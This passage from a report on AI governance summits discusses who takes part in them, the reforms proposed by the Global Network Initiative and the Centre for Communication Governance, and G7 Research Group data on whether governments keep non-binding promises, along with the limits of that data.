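Industry groups, like campaigners, ask for inclusion. In its submission to the UN, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for "meaningful participation by industry" and other stakeholders "on equal footing with governments". Campaigners use almost the same phrase about the groups they want included. A host can therefore satisfy a general call for inclusion by inviting more companies.

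In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members to widen access to AI, according to Brookings. It brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Google.

Unlike companies, many charities and unions exist to speak for people who have less power. But these groups cannot stand in for the wider public, because they have their own priorities and the ones that attend summits tend to have travel budgets and staff who follow AI policy.

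### What the Global Network Initiative and AI Now propose

The most practical proposals for changing the summits come from the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, which both took part in preparations for the Indian summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the two organisations, describes a "participation paradox". Hosts invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

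They write that the Indian government "granted" the terms of inclusion and did not negotiate them, so the next host can take them away. They blame the way the summit series works, with no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts and no system for tracking promises. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, so campaigners could not plan far ahead.

The two organisations list their remedies in the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*. They include:

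- working groups, steering committees or advisory groups through which outsiders can comment on the agenda and on draft outcomes
- a single public source for the timetable, the written submissions, and summaries of how those submissions affected decisions
- consultations at events where campaigners already meet, such as RightsCon and the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa
- help with visas and travel
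- a review of progress on past commitments
- clarity about how governments will choose hosts and coordinate agendas

The summaries could change officials' behaviour, because officials would have to read a suggestion before explaining why it was not adopted. But most of these measures would help organisations rather than individual members of the public.

Some advocates of a narrow agenda want similar reforms. The Oxford memo proposes a small permanent team, coordination between three successive hosts, and meetings between summits to check progress on earlier promises. Governments could keep a public record of commitments without first settling whether the summits should cover societal harms such as bias or focus on threats such as bioweapons.

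Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether civil society should engage with the summits at all. They think voluntary promises can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. In their view, the most important contests are national or, for data centres, very local. They want enforceable regulation and do not propose a better way to run a summit.

A small organisation with two staff has to choose between spending a month preparing for Geneva and spending it on a bill in its own parliament. But the essay does not recommend a boycott. It notes that the British focus on catastrophe ended up provoking a heated debate about present harms, and suggests that campaigners could use the New Delhi summit to challenge the prevailing ideas about AI. They may benefit from the debate around a summit even when its declaration is weak.

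### Whether non-binding promises change conduct

The best evidence on whether governments keep non-binding promises comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies plus the EU. Its summit declarations are also political texts, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked compliance with them every year since 1996. Analysts choose priority commitments from each summit and assess them using a standard coding manual (Rapson and Kirton, 2024). They publish an interim report between summits and a final report before the next one.

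Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The researchers average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that 0 becomes 50%. These are the latest final results, from the G7 Research Group:

| Summit | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Cornwall, 2021 | 90% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 96% |
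| Apulia, 2024 | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 80% |

G7 members have averaged 92% compliance with their promises on AI since 2018, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects since the G7 began, the G7 Research Group found. One of the AI promises was about a societal risk. In 2024, leaders promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) rated seven of the eight members fully compliant and France partially compliant, an average of 94%.

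Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that non-binding texts are not worthless, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers assess only a small selection of promises, such as 20 out of 653 for the Hiroshima summit, according to the G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). They rely on public information, and governments have an incentive to publicize their successes. They also grade what a government did rather than the results, so the 94% does not show that AI made anyone's workplace fairer.

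The average also depends on the category. *G7 France*, a 2026 publication that uses the same research, puts compliance with 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects at 74%, slightly below the overall average. The figure for AI alone is probably based on fewer commitments, so a couple that are hard to meet could lower it noticeably.

The biggest problem is that the scores do not show whether a promise changed what a government did. Governments tend to promise what they already plan to do, so a high score may only mean that they predicted their own behaviour accurately. To find out, researchers would need to know what the same government would have done without the promise. Comparing G7 members with similar countries outside the group would help, but the scores do not include such a comparison.

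The same difficulty applies to the companies' promises in Seoul. The promises drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic study of British AI policy. Compliance by those three therefore proves less than compliance by companies that had no framework when they signed.

A voluntary text can also give lawmakers something to build on. The Oxford memo names the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an initiative that built on the summit commitments. Some of the memo's contributors helped to organise the summits or advised on them, so they are not neutral judges of the series. However, the later rules in the EU and California do address many of the same issues as the Seoul pledge.

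Applying the G7's scores to the AI summits would be risky. The G7 has a few rich members whose officials work together all year, while 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis writes that a declaration is "only as good as its follow-through", and finds that the Indian summit created no means of enforcement.

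A university could start grading the AI summits without any government's permission, as the University of Toronto did with the G7. Its analysts would need promises specific enough that they could tell whether a government had kept them. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) assessed a 2023 promise by G20 leaders to "work together" to share AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. That promise is so vague that almost any government could claim to have complied by sending an official to a meeting on AI.
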